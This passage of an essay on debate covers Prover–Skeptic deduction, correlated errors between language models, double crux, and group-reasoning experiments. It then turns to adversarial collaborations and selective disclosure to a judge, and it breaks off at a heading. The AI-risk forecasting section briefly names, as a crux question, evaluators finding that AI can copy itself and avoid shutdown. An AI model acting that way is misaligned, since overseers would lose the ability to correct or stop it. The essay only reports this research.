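Catarina Dutilh Novaes (2015), in *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction*, treats a mathematical proof as a dialogue between two imaginary people, Prover and Skeptic. Prover wants to establish a conclusion, and Skeptic wants to stop her, though he won't do just anything to succeed. She begins by asking him to grant some premises, and then puts forward further statements that she thinks follow from them. Skeptic can grant what she asks for, ask her to explain a step that goes too fast, or offer a counterexample, which is a situation where everything he has granted is true and her next statement is false.

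Joan, as Prover, asks Ruth to grant that the water comes from either the roof or the tank, that the roof lets water in only when it rains, and that no rain fell during the fortnight in May when the plaster got wet. Ruth grants all three. Joan then concludes that the water in May did not come through the roof. Ruth offers the counterexample that rain from April could have soaked into the loft insulation and dripped out in May. Joan must either give up the step or ask Ruth to grant another premise, such as that the insulation was dry at the end of April. If Ruth doubts that, the sisters have found a question about the insulation that somebody may be able to answer.

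If Prover takes only steps that have no counterexample, she wins no matter what Skeptic does or what information he adds. She might therefore prefer to take enormous steps. Dutilh Novaes imagines a Prover who gets Skeptic to grant the basic axioms of arithmetic and immediately announces Fermat's Last Theorem. Skeptic can't produce a counterexample, because the theorem is true, but the announcement would convince nobody. Skeptic's right to ask for clarification forces Prover to break the leap into steps he can follow. Dutilh Novaes calls the dialogue semi-adversarial because the players compete over each step but share the aim of finding out whether the conclusion holds.

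Skeptic can expose a step that doesn't follow if he can think of a counterexample, and he can dispute a premise if he doubts it. But when both players accept a false premise, neither has a reason to examine it. Granting a premise in a deduction only means agreeing to see what follows from it. If the stain is condensation, Joan's first premise is false, even though the rest of her argument has no errors once she has repaired the step about the insulation.

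*Elenchus* (2026) presents a protocol in which a language model plays a helpful version of Skeptic to a person who is working out a position. The model records what she asserts and denies, and looks for conflicts among these statements. When it finds one, she can retract a statement, reword it to remove the conflict, or dispute the challenge. This should make her position more coherent, but a person whose beliefs are coherent and false could complete the procedure without having to change any of them.

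### When both sides make the same mistake

How often two opponents miss an error depends on how often each of them is wrong and how far their mistakes coincide. Take a yes-or-no question that each side gets wrong with probability p. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one side's mistakes are unrelated to the other's and 1 if they always go wrong together. Then:

probability that both are wrong = p² + r·p(1 − p)

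The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. The second is the extra overlap from anything that misleads both sides, such as having read the same mistaken book. On a yes-or-no question, two sides who are both wrong give the same answer, so neither objects. If one side is wrong, the other disagrees with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). The table gives the results when each side is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

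| Correlation between errors | Both sides wrong | Share of one side's errors on which the other disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the two sides' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an opponent who is right nine times out of ten will miss more than half of the other side's mistakes. They might still catch some of these by comparing their reasons even when they agree.

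Several recent tests have measured how much language models share their mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models with downloadable weights judge the same claims separately. They adjusted the threshold for a "yes" because the models called too many claims true. Pairs of models then accepted the same false claim 13.3 per cent of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.25. Independent errors at the same rates would have produced 9.3 per cent, so the models shared errors mostly because each was often wrong.

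Pairing models from different families, such as a Llama with a Qwen, did little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured this with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, the rate of shared error was slightly higher across families. The formula helps explain why diversity made so little difference. If each side's error rate (p) is 0.1 and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.5, halving each side's error rate cuts shared errors from 5.5 to 2.6 per cent. Diversity alone would have to lower the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.18 to achieve the same improvement.

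Other tests have found much more overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so models may not become better critics of each other as they improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, now an old model, with those of a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this affects human forecasters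 too.

All these models answered alone, so the results show only how often they would have had nothing to argue about. More hopefully, at least one of the 15 models in the Colombian test had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A vote can't pick out that model when most of the others agree on a different answer, but the model might do better if it could show them why it was right.

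Someone who doesn't know the answer can still detect some shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more, of which exactly one is true. If two models accept both claims, anyone can see that both have contradicted themselves without checking the arithmetic. With the adjusted threshold, between 30 and 78 per cent of the models' shared errors showed up in this way, depending on the type of question. In the rest, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks like a correct answer to someone who doesn't know which claim is true.

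### Looking for a crux

Skeptic examines Prover's argument from the start, but most of its steps may have nothing to do with why two people disagree. *Double crux* is a procedure for finding the part that explains their disagreement. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques.

The two people first make their disagreement concrete enough that both would recognise an answer. Each then asks what would change her mind, and they look for a shared crux, a statement that would change one person's view if it were true and the other's if it were false. They imagine each result to check that it really would change their minds. Then they find out whether the statement is true. If they can't check it directly, they look for something related that they can check, or treat the statement as their new disagreement and begin again.

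For the sisters, a double crux might be whether the stain would keep growing if they kept the tank drained for a wet month. Joan would give up the tank theory if it did, and Ruth would give up the roof theory if it didn't. They wouldn't need to argue about the age of the house or what each remembers from March.

The procedure works best when the sisters expect different results. A perfect reasoner never expects new evidence to move her opinion in a particular direction. So if both sisters gave the same probability that the stain would grow, they could not expect the test to bring them closer on average. But if Ruth is 80 per cent sure that it will grow and Joan is 80 per cent sure that it won't, the result will surprise one of them.

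Many disagreements may not have a double crux. Ruth's view might rest on ten considerations, and refuting any one of them wouldn't change her mind. Or the sisters might disagree about what counts as evidence, and then each search for a crux would lead them further back into questions of method. When CFAR introduced double crux, it was fairly settled on the idea but not on how to put it into practice, and Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux*, in the organisation's handbook, is labelled "preliminary/tentative". The crux itself may also do little, and people may benefit mainly from doing something together other than trying to win.

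### Simulated arguers

In *Debate Dynamics* (2012), the philosopher Gregor Betz uses computer simulations to study whether exchanging arguments leads to the truth. He models a position as a list that marks each sentence in the debate as true or false. An argument consists of premises and a conclusion that follows from them, and it rules out any position that accepts all the premises but rejects the conclusion. When a new argument rules out a debater's position, she moves to a coherent position that changes as few of her answers as possible.

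One of the possible positions is the truth, which gets every sentence right. No valid argument can rule it out, because true premises don't have false consequences, so each new argument can only eliminate other positions. Betz measures how far the arguments have narrowed the options by a debate's *inferential density*, which is zero when every position is still open and one when only a single position remains. In his simulations, the arguers tend to move closer to each other and to the truth as the density rises. Their agreement is a good sign that they are right only after a great many arguments. They do better when they argue from premises that the opponent already accepts.

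A single argument may still do harm. Suppose Ruth believes that the roof is the only source of water, that the plaster got wet in a dry fortnight, and that rainwater never lingers in the loft. Joan points out that the first two beliefs imply that rainwater does linger there. Ruth can make her beliefs consistent by giving up any one of the three. If the water actually came from the tank and the loft drains quickly, only giving up her belief about the roof brings her nearer to the truth. She would need further arguments, about the plaster and the loft, to rule out the other two changes.

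The same example shows how arguing can widen a disagreement. Before Joan spoke, the sisters disagreed only about whether the roof was the sole source. If Ruth responds by deciding that rainwater lingers, they will disagree about the loft as well, even though neither has made a logical mistake or ignored the other.

In *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents* (2022), Felix Kopecky used a model in the same tradition as Betz's and found that exchanging arguments can polarise a population even if nobody copies their friends or distrusts strangers. His simulations suggest that polarisation is weaker when people argue from premises that others hold than when they argue from their own premises to support their own views.

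Betz and Kopecky don't contradict each other, because the arguers may move apart for a long time before there are enough arguments to bring them together. Real disputes may end at any point before that. Real people also put forward invalid arguments, which can rule out the truth, and they don't always revise their beliefs when someone catches them in a contradiction.

### Groups that solve puzzles

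Experiments with logical puzzles provide the best evidence that people do revise their premises. The psychologist Peter Wason devised the most famous of these puzzles in 1966. In one version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Turning over the 4 can't reveal such a pair.

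David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of the task to 143 undergraduates for *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998). Only 9 per cent of the 32 who worked alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent of the 20 groups of five or six. If groups had succeeded only when at least one member could have solved the task alone, about 40 per cent of them would have done so. Some groups therefore seem to have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* cites later studies with smaller but still large gaps, of 9 per cent alone against 50 per cent in groups, and 20 per cent against 63 per cent.

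A group might also do well because the person with the right answer is the most confident and the others give in. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) used other puzzles to try to separate the effect of confidence from that of argument. In one, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her.

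The researchers gave this puzzle to 215 people online, then showed each a short written argument against their answer. The arguments came from earlier participants and contained no signs of confidence. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds, and 62 of them could explain why the new answer was right. None of the 19 people who had understood the puzzle switched to the wrong answer. People who had been very sure of their wrong answer were about as likely to change it as people who had been less sure.

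Trouche and colleagues tested whether the winning argument had persuaded people merely by sounding clever. They altered the puzzle so that "cannot be determined" became the right answer, then presented the same argument for "yes", which was now invalid. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded by it.

They then had 98 students in Switzerland solve the original puzzle alone and afterwards in groups of three to five. Of the 87 students analysed, 22 per cent were right alone and 63 per cent after discussion. All 11 groups with a member who had understood the puzzle beforehand adopted that member's answer. In five of those groups, everyone else had agreed on a different answer, and in four of the 11, no member with the right answer was the most confident. Another three groups found the answer although every member had started out wrong. The students then tried two new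 puzzles alone, one of which had a different answer, and 39 per cent got both right, which shows that many had learned how to solve such problems.

The researchers excluded one group in which a member had found the right answer but the others did not adopt it. That group had argued that "married" and "not married" don't cover everybody, since widowers and people in civil unions might fit neither. The objection was reasonable and the exclusion seems fair, but including the group would have made the score 11 groups out of 12.

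Even here, about 60 per cent of the people with the wrong answer kept it after they read the correct explanation. Confidence has mattered more in other experiments. Trouche and colleagues describe a study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident person was wrong, and seven of these pairs adopted that person's answer. In another experiment, by Aramovich and Larson, people who alone had the right answer but felt unsure of it tended not to mention it, so their groups never considered the argument for it.

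### Why people might reason better together

In *Reasoning as a social competence*, Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier use the gap between solitary and group performance on Wason's task to support their *argumentative theory* of reasoning. According to this theory, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to convince others and to evaluate others' arguments. A person who reasons alone tends to collect support for what she already believes and to be satisfied with weak support. She is much more demanding when somebody else wants to change her mind. If that is right, a bias that looks like a defect in a solitary thinker may be a fair division of labour in a group, because each member argues for her own view and the others look for its faults.

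The theory fits the experiments well, and it would explain why Ruth needs Joan to doubt her. But the experiments can't show what reasoning evolved for. Some philosophers agree that people reason best together but think the purpose of reasoning is to acquire knowledge. In their view, a group finds arguments and catches errors with less effort than one person could. Others, including Dutilh Novaes, give more weight to culture. They think people learn practices of argument from those around them, and that deductive reasoning grew out of such practices. Most of the group experiments used participants from rich Western countries, which makes it harder to tell an evolved ability from a learned one.

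Another difficulty is that groups may not need arguments to improve. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* found that competing bidders in auctions learned to solve the Wason task about as well as members of ordinary discussion groups. The paper attributed this to pooled information and to feedback from the bidders' gains and losses. A person who loses money on a wrong answer can learn from the loss without anyone explaining the error, though few real disputes give such prompt feedback.

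Discussion seems to help with more than puzzles. *Thinking together* (2026) lists studies in which it improved the detection of lies, medical diagnosis, judicial decisions, and forecasts of economic and political events. In these tasks, unlike in Wason's card puzzle, nobody can prove her answer to the others.

### Scientists who test their dispute together

Scientists who disagree usually publish separately, and each side designs the studies it thinks are fair. In an *adversarial collaboration*, they design a study together and agree beforehand on what each theory predicts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea, hoping it would make science more cumulative. Adversarial collaboration resembles double crux in that both sides have to name a result that would count against them.

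One of the largest adversarial collaborations tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is the ability of a network to influence itself, and its proponents place it mainly towards the back of the brain. Before the test, proponents of both theories helped write down the predictions and the criteria for passing and failing. Researchers who favoured neither theory then collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results.

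The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded their brain activity with one of three methods. Proponents of the workspace theory had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Proponents of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the image.

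Both sides got some things right. For example, activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the image, and the prefrontal cortex carried some information about what people saw. But the researchers generally found no second burst, and they found no sustained synchronisation at the back of the brain. Insensitive instruments are unlikely to explain the missing burst because, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) points out, the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the images appeared.

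The collaboration exposed errors on both sides but did not produce agreement. The consortium declined to give a verdict, and proponents of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen that disagreement could persist because the experiment tested claims about where and when things happen in the brain, and a theorist can revise those claims while keeping the mathematical or computational core of the theory. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, have since set out plans to test both theories in non-human primates and mice.

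This pattern seems to be common. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34 per cent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers. Hardly anyone abandoned a theory. One scholar remarked that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Another reported a clear correction, having learned through the collaboration that one of the team's own analytical decisions was partly responsible for the contradiction between its results and the existing model.

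These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied came from a project that had led to a publication or was close to one, so the sample is missing opponents who fell out and gave up.

### Forecasters who could not agree about AI

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were worried experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

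The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and talking, online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. They were also asked to look for cruxes, mostly questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100 as much as possible.

| Median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
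|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

The worried group's median forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times as high at the end. Many participants whose forecasts changed attributed the change to something other than the arguments they had heard. These are the forecasts of 22 people in the spring of 2023, so they are a poor guide to what anyone should think now, but they are more useful as evidence about the effects of argument.

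Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because the institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out that group's first point, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

The two groups' long-run forecasts were similar. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or well-being, at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. But they differed greatly about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

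The search for a double crux mostly failed. One of the best candidates was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median pair by only about 1.2 points. The two groups usually cared most about different questions. The worried participants wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

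The groups also started from different general assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The worried participants expected a more intelligent species to displace a less intelligent one, as humans did with many large mammals. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. This might be a difference in temperament, or it might follow from their positions, because someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while an opponent can point to past experience.

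The study appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The closest thing to a follow-up on the forecasts concerns an earlier, larger tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 participants. In September 2025, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported on the 38 questions that had answers by then. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and domain experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

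Accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so the results are little help in deciding whose estimate for 2100 to trust, even if they might seem to favor the worried side. The next large batch of questions will have answers in 2030.

### Where a sound argument wins

The students in Switzerland settled the question about Linda during a class, while the forecasters argued for eight weeks and hardly changed their minds, so more time and effort were evidently not enough. According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, the right answer tends to win in a group when the members share a way of thinking that lets one of them conclusively demonstrate that an answer is correct or incorrect. The Linda puzzle meets this condition well because everyone accepts the premises and there are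 only two cases, which each listener can go through in her head.

The consciousness researchers agreed on what to measure, but the result bore only indirectly on their main disagreement. A claim about the prefrontal cortex depended on the burst of activity that turned out to be missing. The claim that consciousness is a kind of workspace did not, so people could accept the data and keep their theories. The scholar who found a questionable analytical decision was in a better position, because the contradiction came partly from that one decision.

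The forecasters could not find anything to measure before 2030 that would matter much to both sides. Their disagreement came largely from different assumptions about how the world usually changes, rather than from any single fact or logical step. Like the sisters with different starting odds, they could understand each other's arguments perfectly and still disagree almost as much as before.

This may not be the whole explanation. The puzzles also had low stakes, and nobody's career depended on the answers. In Zarnoth and Sniezek's pairs, confident people successfully defended wrong answers even though the problems had simple proofs. But groups have improved at medical diagnosis, where proofs are rare. An experiment that varied only how easily people could demonstrate the answer, with the same participants and stakes, would be better evidence than a comparison of such different studies.

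Trouche and colleagues could tell that the groups had converged on the truth because they knew the answer to their puzzle, whereas nobody knows the answer for AI risk. Twenty per cent and 0.12 per cent can't both be good estimates from the same evidence, but eight weeks of argument between capable people did not establish which was wrong.

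## Choosing what to reveal: opposed parties who withhold but do not lie

Nobody had to rule on the forecasters' disagreement about AI, so neither group had much to gain by hiding evidence from the other. Ruth and Joan have more to gain, because their father will decide which tradesman to call. Suppose each daughter now wants above all to win. Neither lies, and their father can check anything they show him, but each may withhold documents. How well he decides will depend on what each daughter could find and whether he understands why she showed him some of it and withheld the rest.

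### What selected evidence is worth

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he may leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have blue stamps. This is valid evidence, and so is each of his other points. If the box has enough features to choose from, it seems he could make you believe whatever he likes.

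Yudkowsky uses a simpler case to explain what has gone wrong. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Somebody flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Your conclusion should depend on how he chose which flips to report.

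| The speaker's rule | What the listener can infer about the other flips | Odds that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show | Nothing | 8 to 1 |
| Report every head and no tails | All seven were tails | 1 to 16 |
| Report these three only if all ten flips make a bias towards heads more than 98 per cent likely | At least five of the seven were heads | At least 64 to 1 |

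So the listener should ask how likely this speaker was to say these words if the coin favours heads, and how likely if it favours tails. Knowing only that three flips were heads isn't enough to answer either question.

In the discussion under the essay, Yudkowsky says that your estimate should rise while a clever arguer talks and drop when he stops, because only then do you learn that he has no more evidence for his side. So even though everything he mentions supports his side, you can still follow the rule that nobody should expect new evidence to move her opinion in a particular direction. Suppose he reports every head, one at a time. After the third head, when there may be more to come, you should be about 59 per cent sure that the coin favours heads. If he then stops, your estimate should fall to about 6 per cent.

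Yudkowsky warns against using this reasoning to dismiss any unwelcome argument on the grounds that somebody selected it. If you already know the best arguments for your own side, you have no reason to suppose there are others you haven't heard, so the unwelcome facts count in full. Selection matters most when you are new to a question and have heard only one side.

Courts usually deal with the problem by hearing two opposed sides, so somebody has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious investigator when there are only two boxes, but he is less hopeful about questions with many sides.

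### Why silence can give an arguer away

Even a single interested party may reveal everything. Suppose a plumber has inspected the tank and graded it from 1 (almost certainly sound) to 5 (almost certainly leaking). The father thinks all five grades are equally likely. He knows that Joan has the report and wants the tank to look as bad as possible.

If the grade is 5, Joan will show it, so her father can take silence to mean a grade between 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average. But then Joan would also rather show a 3 or a 4 than have him assume 2.5. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, which is 1.5 on average, so she would show a 2 as well. The only grade left is 1, and Joan gains nothing by hiding it because her father can work it out. Economists call this *unravelling*.

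It works only if the father knows that the report exists, knows what Joan wants and can follow several steps of reasoning. Joan must also be able to show the report with little trouble or expense. If her father thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the plumber came, Joan can safely hide a 1 or a 2. When she shows nothing, there is no report five times out of seven, so her father's best estimate of the grade is about 2.6, which is better for the tank theory than a 1 or a 2.

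If he is 90 per cent sure that the plumber came, his best estimate falls to about 1.7 when Joan says nothing, and she hides only a 1. So the more evidence a judge expects an arguer to have, the more suspicious he should be when she doesn't produce any.

Real people seem not to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. Some participants had private information, which they disclosed when it was favourable and withheld when it was unfavourable. Many of the others underestimated how unfavourable the withheld information was, at least without repeated feedback. On average, those who withheld information correctly predicted how the others would respond.

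### When a rival makes up for a naive judge

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, and found that whether it does depends on the judge. A sophisticated judge who knows what there is to find out, and what the parties want, may not need competition. For example, the father who knew about the plumber's report could learn the grade from Joan alone.

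If the judge lacks this sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough to lead him to the truth. Suppose the stain comes from condensation that forms because both sisters keep forgetting to air the bathroom, and each has seen humidity readings that prove it. They argue fiercely about the roof and the tank, but neither wants their father to see the readings. If he doesn't know the readings exist, he can't conclude anything from their absence.

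Sharply opposed interests can protect even a naive judge. Suppose both sisters have a copy of the report, and the father assumes an average grade of 3 whenever he doesn't see it. If the real grade is 2, Joan would leave him at 3, but Ruth will show him the report. If it is 4, Joan will show it. Whichever way he is mistaken, one of his daughters wants to correct him, so he never has to interpret a silence. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) review these results in *Competition in Persuasion* and give the general condition that, in every possible state of the world, some party must want the judge to know the true state.

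Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also help a naive judge who is trying to do what is best for the parties. In other settings, a judge needs both competing parties and scepticism about what they leave out.

The father is protected in this example only if Ruth has a copy of the report. If only Joan has one, he has to interpret her silence again, which a naive judge does badly.

### Ten documents and one poor searcher

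Suppose ten equally informative documents bear on the ceiling, of which six point to the roof and four to the tank. If both sisters can find all of them, Ruth shows her father the six and Joan shows him the four. He sees all ten, though neither sister has to show him anything that hurts her own case.

Suppose Ruth still finds everything, but Joan lives abroad and finds each of her four documents with probability one half. On average the father sees six documents against two. If each document doubles the odds in favour of its side, the full set gives odds of 4 to 1 for the roof, or 80 per cent, while the set he typically sees gives 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. He will call a roofer either way, but he will be much too confident. If eight documents had pointed to the tank instead of four, the full set would have favoured the tank, but he would typically have seen six against four and called a roofer.

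The father can correct for this if he knows how much Joan is likely to have missed. If she finds half of the documents and shows him two, there are probably about four. But if he wrongly believes she finds only a quarter, he will think there are eight and call a plumber.

Even with the right search rate, this correction is accurate only on average. One time in four, Joan will find three documents, which the father would scale up to six and call a tie. One time in sixteen, she will find all four, and he would scale them up to eight. He could do better by also considering how many documents such a dispute is likely to have, but he would still need to know how well each daughter had searched.

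Making the sisters' information symmetric can make the father's decision worse. If Ruth also finds each of her documents with probability one half, he sees three against two on average, which is the right proportion. But about 17 per cent of the time he will see more documents for the tank than for the roof, and about 21 per cent of the time he will see equal numbers. Neither could happen when Ruth found all six. The change is fairer to Joan, but it removes an advantage that happened to help the side with more evidence, though the father can't know in advance which side that is.

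### Getting the arguers to search

How much Joan finds may also depend on how hard she tries. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, studied an employer who needs information that takes effort to gather. He can't see how hard his employees search for it, and he can pay them only according to what he decides. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result, the employer does better with two advocates who have opposed interests than with one unbiased employee, because he either gets more information or pays less for it.

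The ceiling example helps show why. Suppose the father asks a neighbour to look for evidence that the roof is at fault and evidence that the tank is. If she finds strong evidence for both, he will probably wait before calling anyone, as he would if she had found nothing. So he can't reward her for being thorough by tying her pay to his decision. If he pays her only when he calls a tradesman, she has a reason to stop searching, or to keep quiet, once she has a good case for one cause. But if Ruth gets a bonus when he calls a roofer and Joan gets one when he calls a plumber, each will work hard on her half of the search.

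Competition would not encourage them in this way if they wanted the same outcome. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when information is costly and everyone wants more of it, each party may leave the work to the others. Even opposed advocates may not search equally well. If Ruth can afford a surveyor and Joan can't, their father will have the same problem as with the ten documents.

### Unequal information and the burden of proof

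*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares two ways of settling a dispute. In an *adversarial* procedure, two opposed parties make their cases to an arbitrator. In an *inquisitorial* procedure, the arbitrator investigates the dispute himself and then decides. In Shin's model, the parties may withhold evidence but can't misrepresent it, and either may turn out to have none. Shin assumes that the arbitrator would be as well informed as the parties on average, and shows that the adversarial procedure is still strictly better.

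This is surprising because the arbitrator seems to be exchanging one unbiased source for two biased ones. It works because he can decide who has the burden of proof. Suppose the father initially thinks the roof and the tank are equally likely to be the cause. Each daughter either finds conclusive proof of the true cause or finds nothing, and she shows proof only if it helps her. Ruth has a 60 per cent chance of finding proof and Joan has a 90 per cent chance.

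If neither shows him anything, the father should suspect the roof. Joan would have stayed silent only 10 per cent of the time if the tank were leaking, and Ruth 40 per cent of the time if the roof were, so the odds are 4 to 1 for the roof. He should therefore call a roofer unless Joan proves her case. He will then be wrong only if the tank is leaking and Joan found nothing, which happens 5 per cent of the time. If he instead puts the burden of proof on Ruth, he will be wrong 20 per cent of the time.

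The table compares this with a case in which the father investigates the ceiling himself, and his chance of finding proof is the average of his daughters' chances. Ruth's chance stays at 60 per cent.

| Joan's chance of finding proof | Father wrong after hearing both daughters | Father wrong after investigating himself |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 27.5% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 5% | 12.5% |

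When Joan's chance rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the father who listens to his daughters gains nothing, but when it rises from 60 to 90, his error rate falls by 15 percentage points. For a father who investigates for himself, the error rate falls by 7.5 points each time. This is a simple case of what Shin (1997), an earlier version of the paper, identified as the source of the adversarial advantage. Each improvement in an interested party's information helps more than the last, which is not true of the arbitrator's own information. The two procedures tie in the example when the sisters are equally well informed, but the adversarial procedure does strictly better in Shin's more general model.

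Inequality between the arguers can therefore help a judge who understands it, but it harms one who gets it backwards or doesn't notice it, as the father did when he counted Joan's two documents at face value. So Shin's result strongly supports hearing both sides, provided the judge has a good idea of what each side could have known.

### When rivals reveal less

More competition doesn't always produce more information. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which two companies each sell a drug. Each drug has a 20 per cent chance of being highly effective for any given patient. Half the patients will buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half will buy that drug only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be highly effective for them. Each company can either publish nothing or let every patient learn whether its drug would be highly effective for them. The table gives the percentage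 of all patients who buy each company's drug, with company 1 first.

| | Company 2 publishes nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 publishes nothing** | 25, 25 | 40, 20 |
| **Company 1 reveals** | 20, 40 | 34, 34 |

If neither company reveals anything, only the less demanding half of patients buy, and the companies share them equally. If only company 1 reveals, the 20 per cent of patients for whom its drug works well all buy it, but the less demanding patients among the other 80 per cent buy from company 2. If both reveal, many of the demanding patients find a drug worth buying, and both companies sell more than when neither reveals anything.

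But each company sells more by keeping quiet, whatever its rival does, so when they compete, neither reveals anything. If they colluded to maximise their joint sales, they would reveal everything, and patients would be better off.

The problem disappears if each company can also test its rival's drug, because each would then want to publish the truth about the other's product. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved more generally that if any one party could always supply as much additional information alone as all of them could together, competition can never leave the audience with less information than collusion, whatever the parties want. If some party can't do this, collusion would reveal more for some preferences the parties might have. For the sisters, this suggests that each should have access to the whole house, since Joan may be the only one with a motive to look for evidence that the roof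 is sound.

The result applies to parties who choose what tests to run, must publish the results, and act at the same time. When they take turns, each may keep quiet for fear that speaking would lead the others to reveal something worse. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out useful information with useless messages. This may not hold in practice, for example when a party can bury one important page in ten boxes of documents.

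The drug companies' joint sales depended on what they published, so they weren't competing for a fixed number of buyers. In a *zero-sum* contest, whatever one side gains the other loses, so the parties can't both benefit from keeping the audience ignorant. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) studied parties in such contests who can run independent tests. They found that for most zero-sum preferences, the audience learns the whole truth in every equilibrium (a situation where no party could do better by changing only its own strategy). When there are just two possible answers, this holds as long as at least one party isn't indifferent to what the audience learns.

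### When the judge cannot verify what he hears

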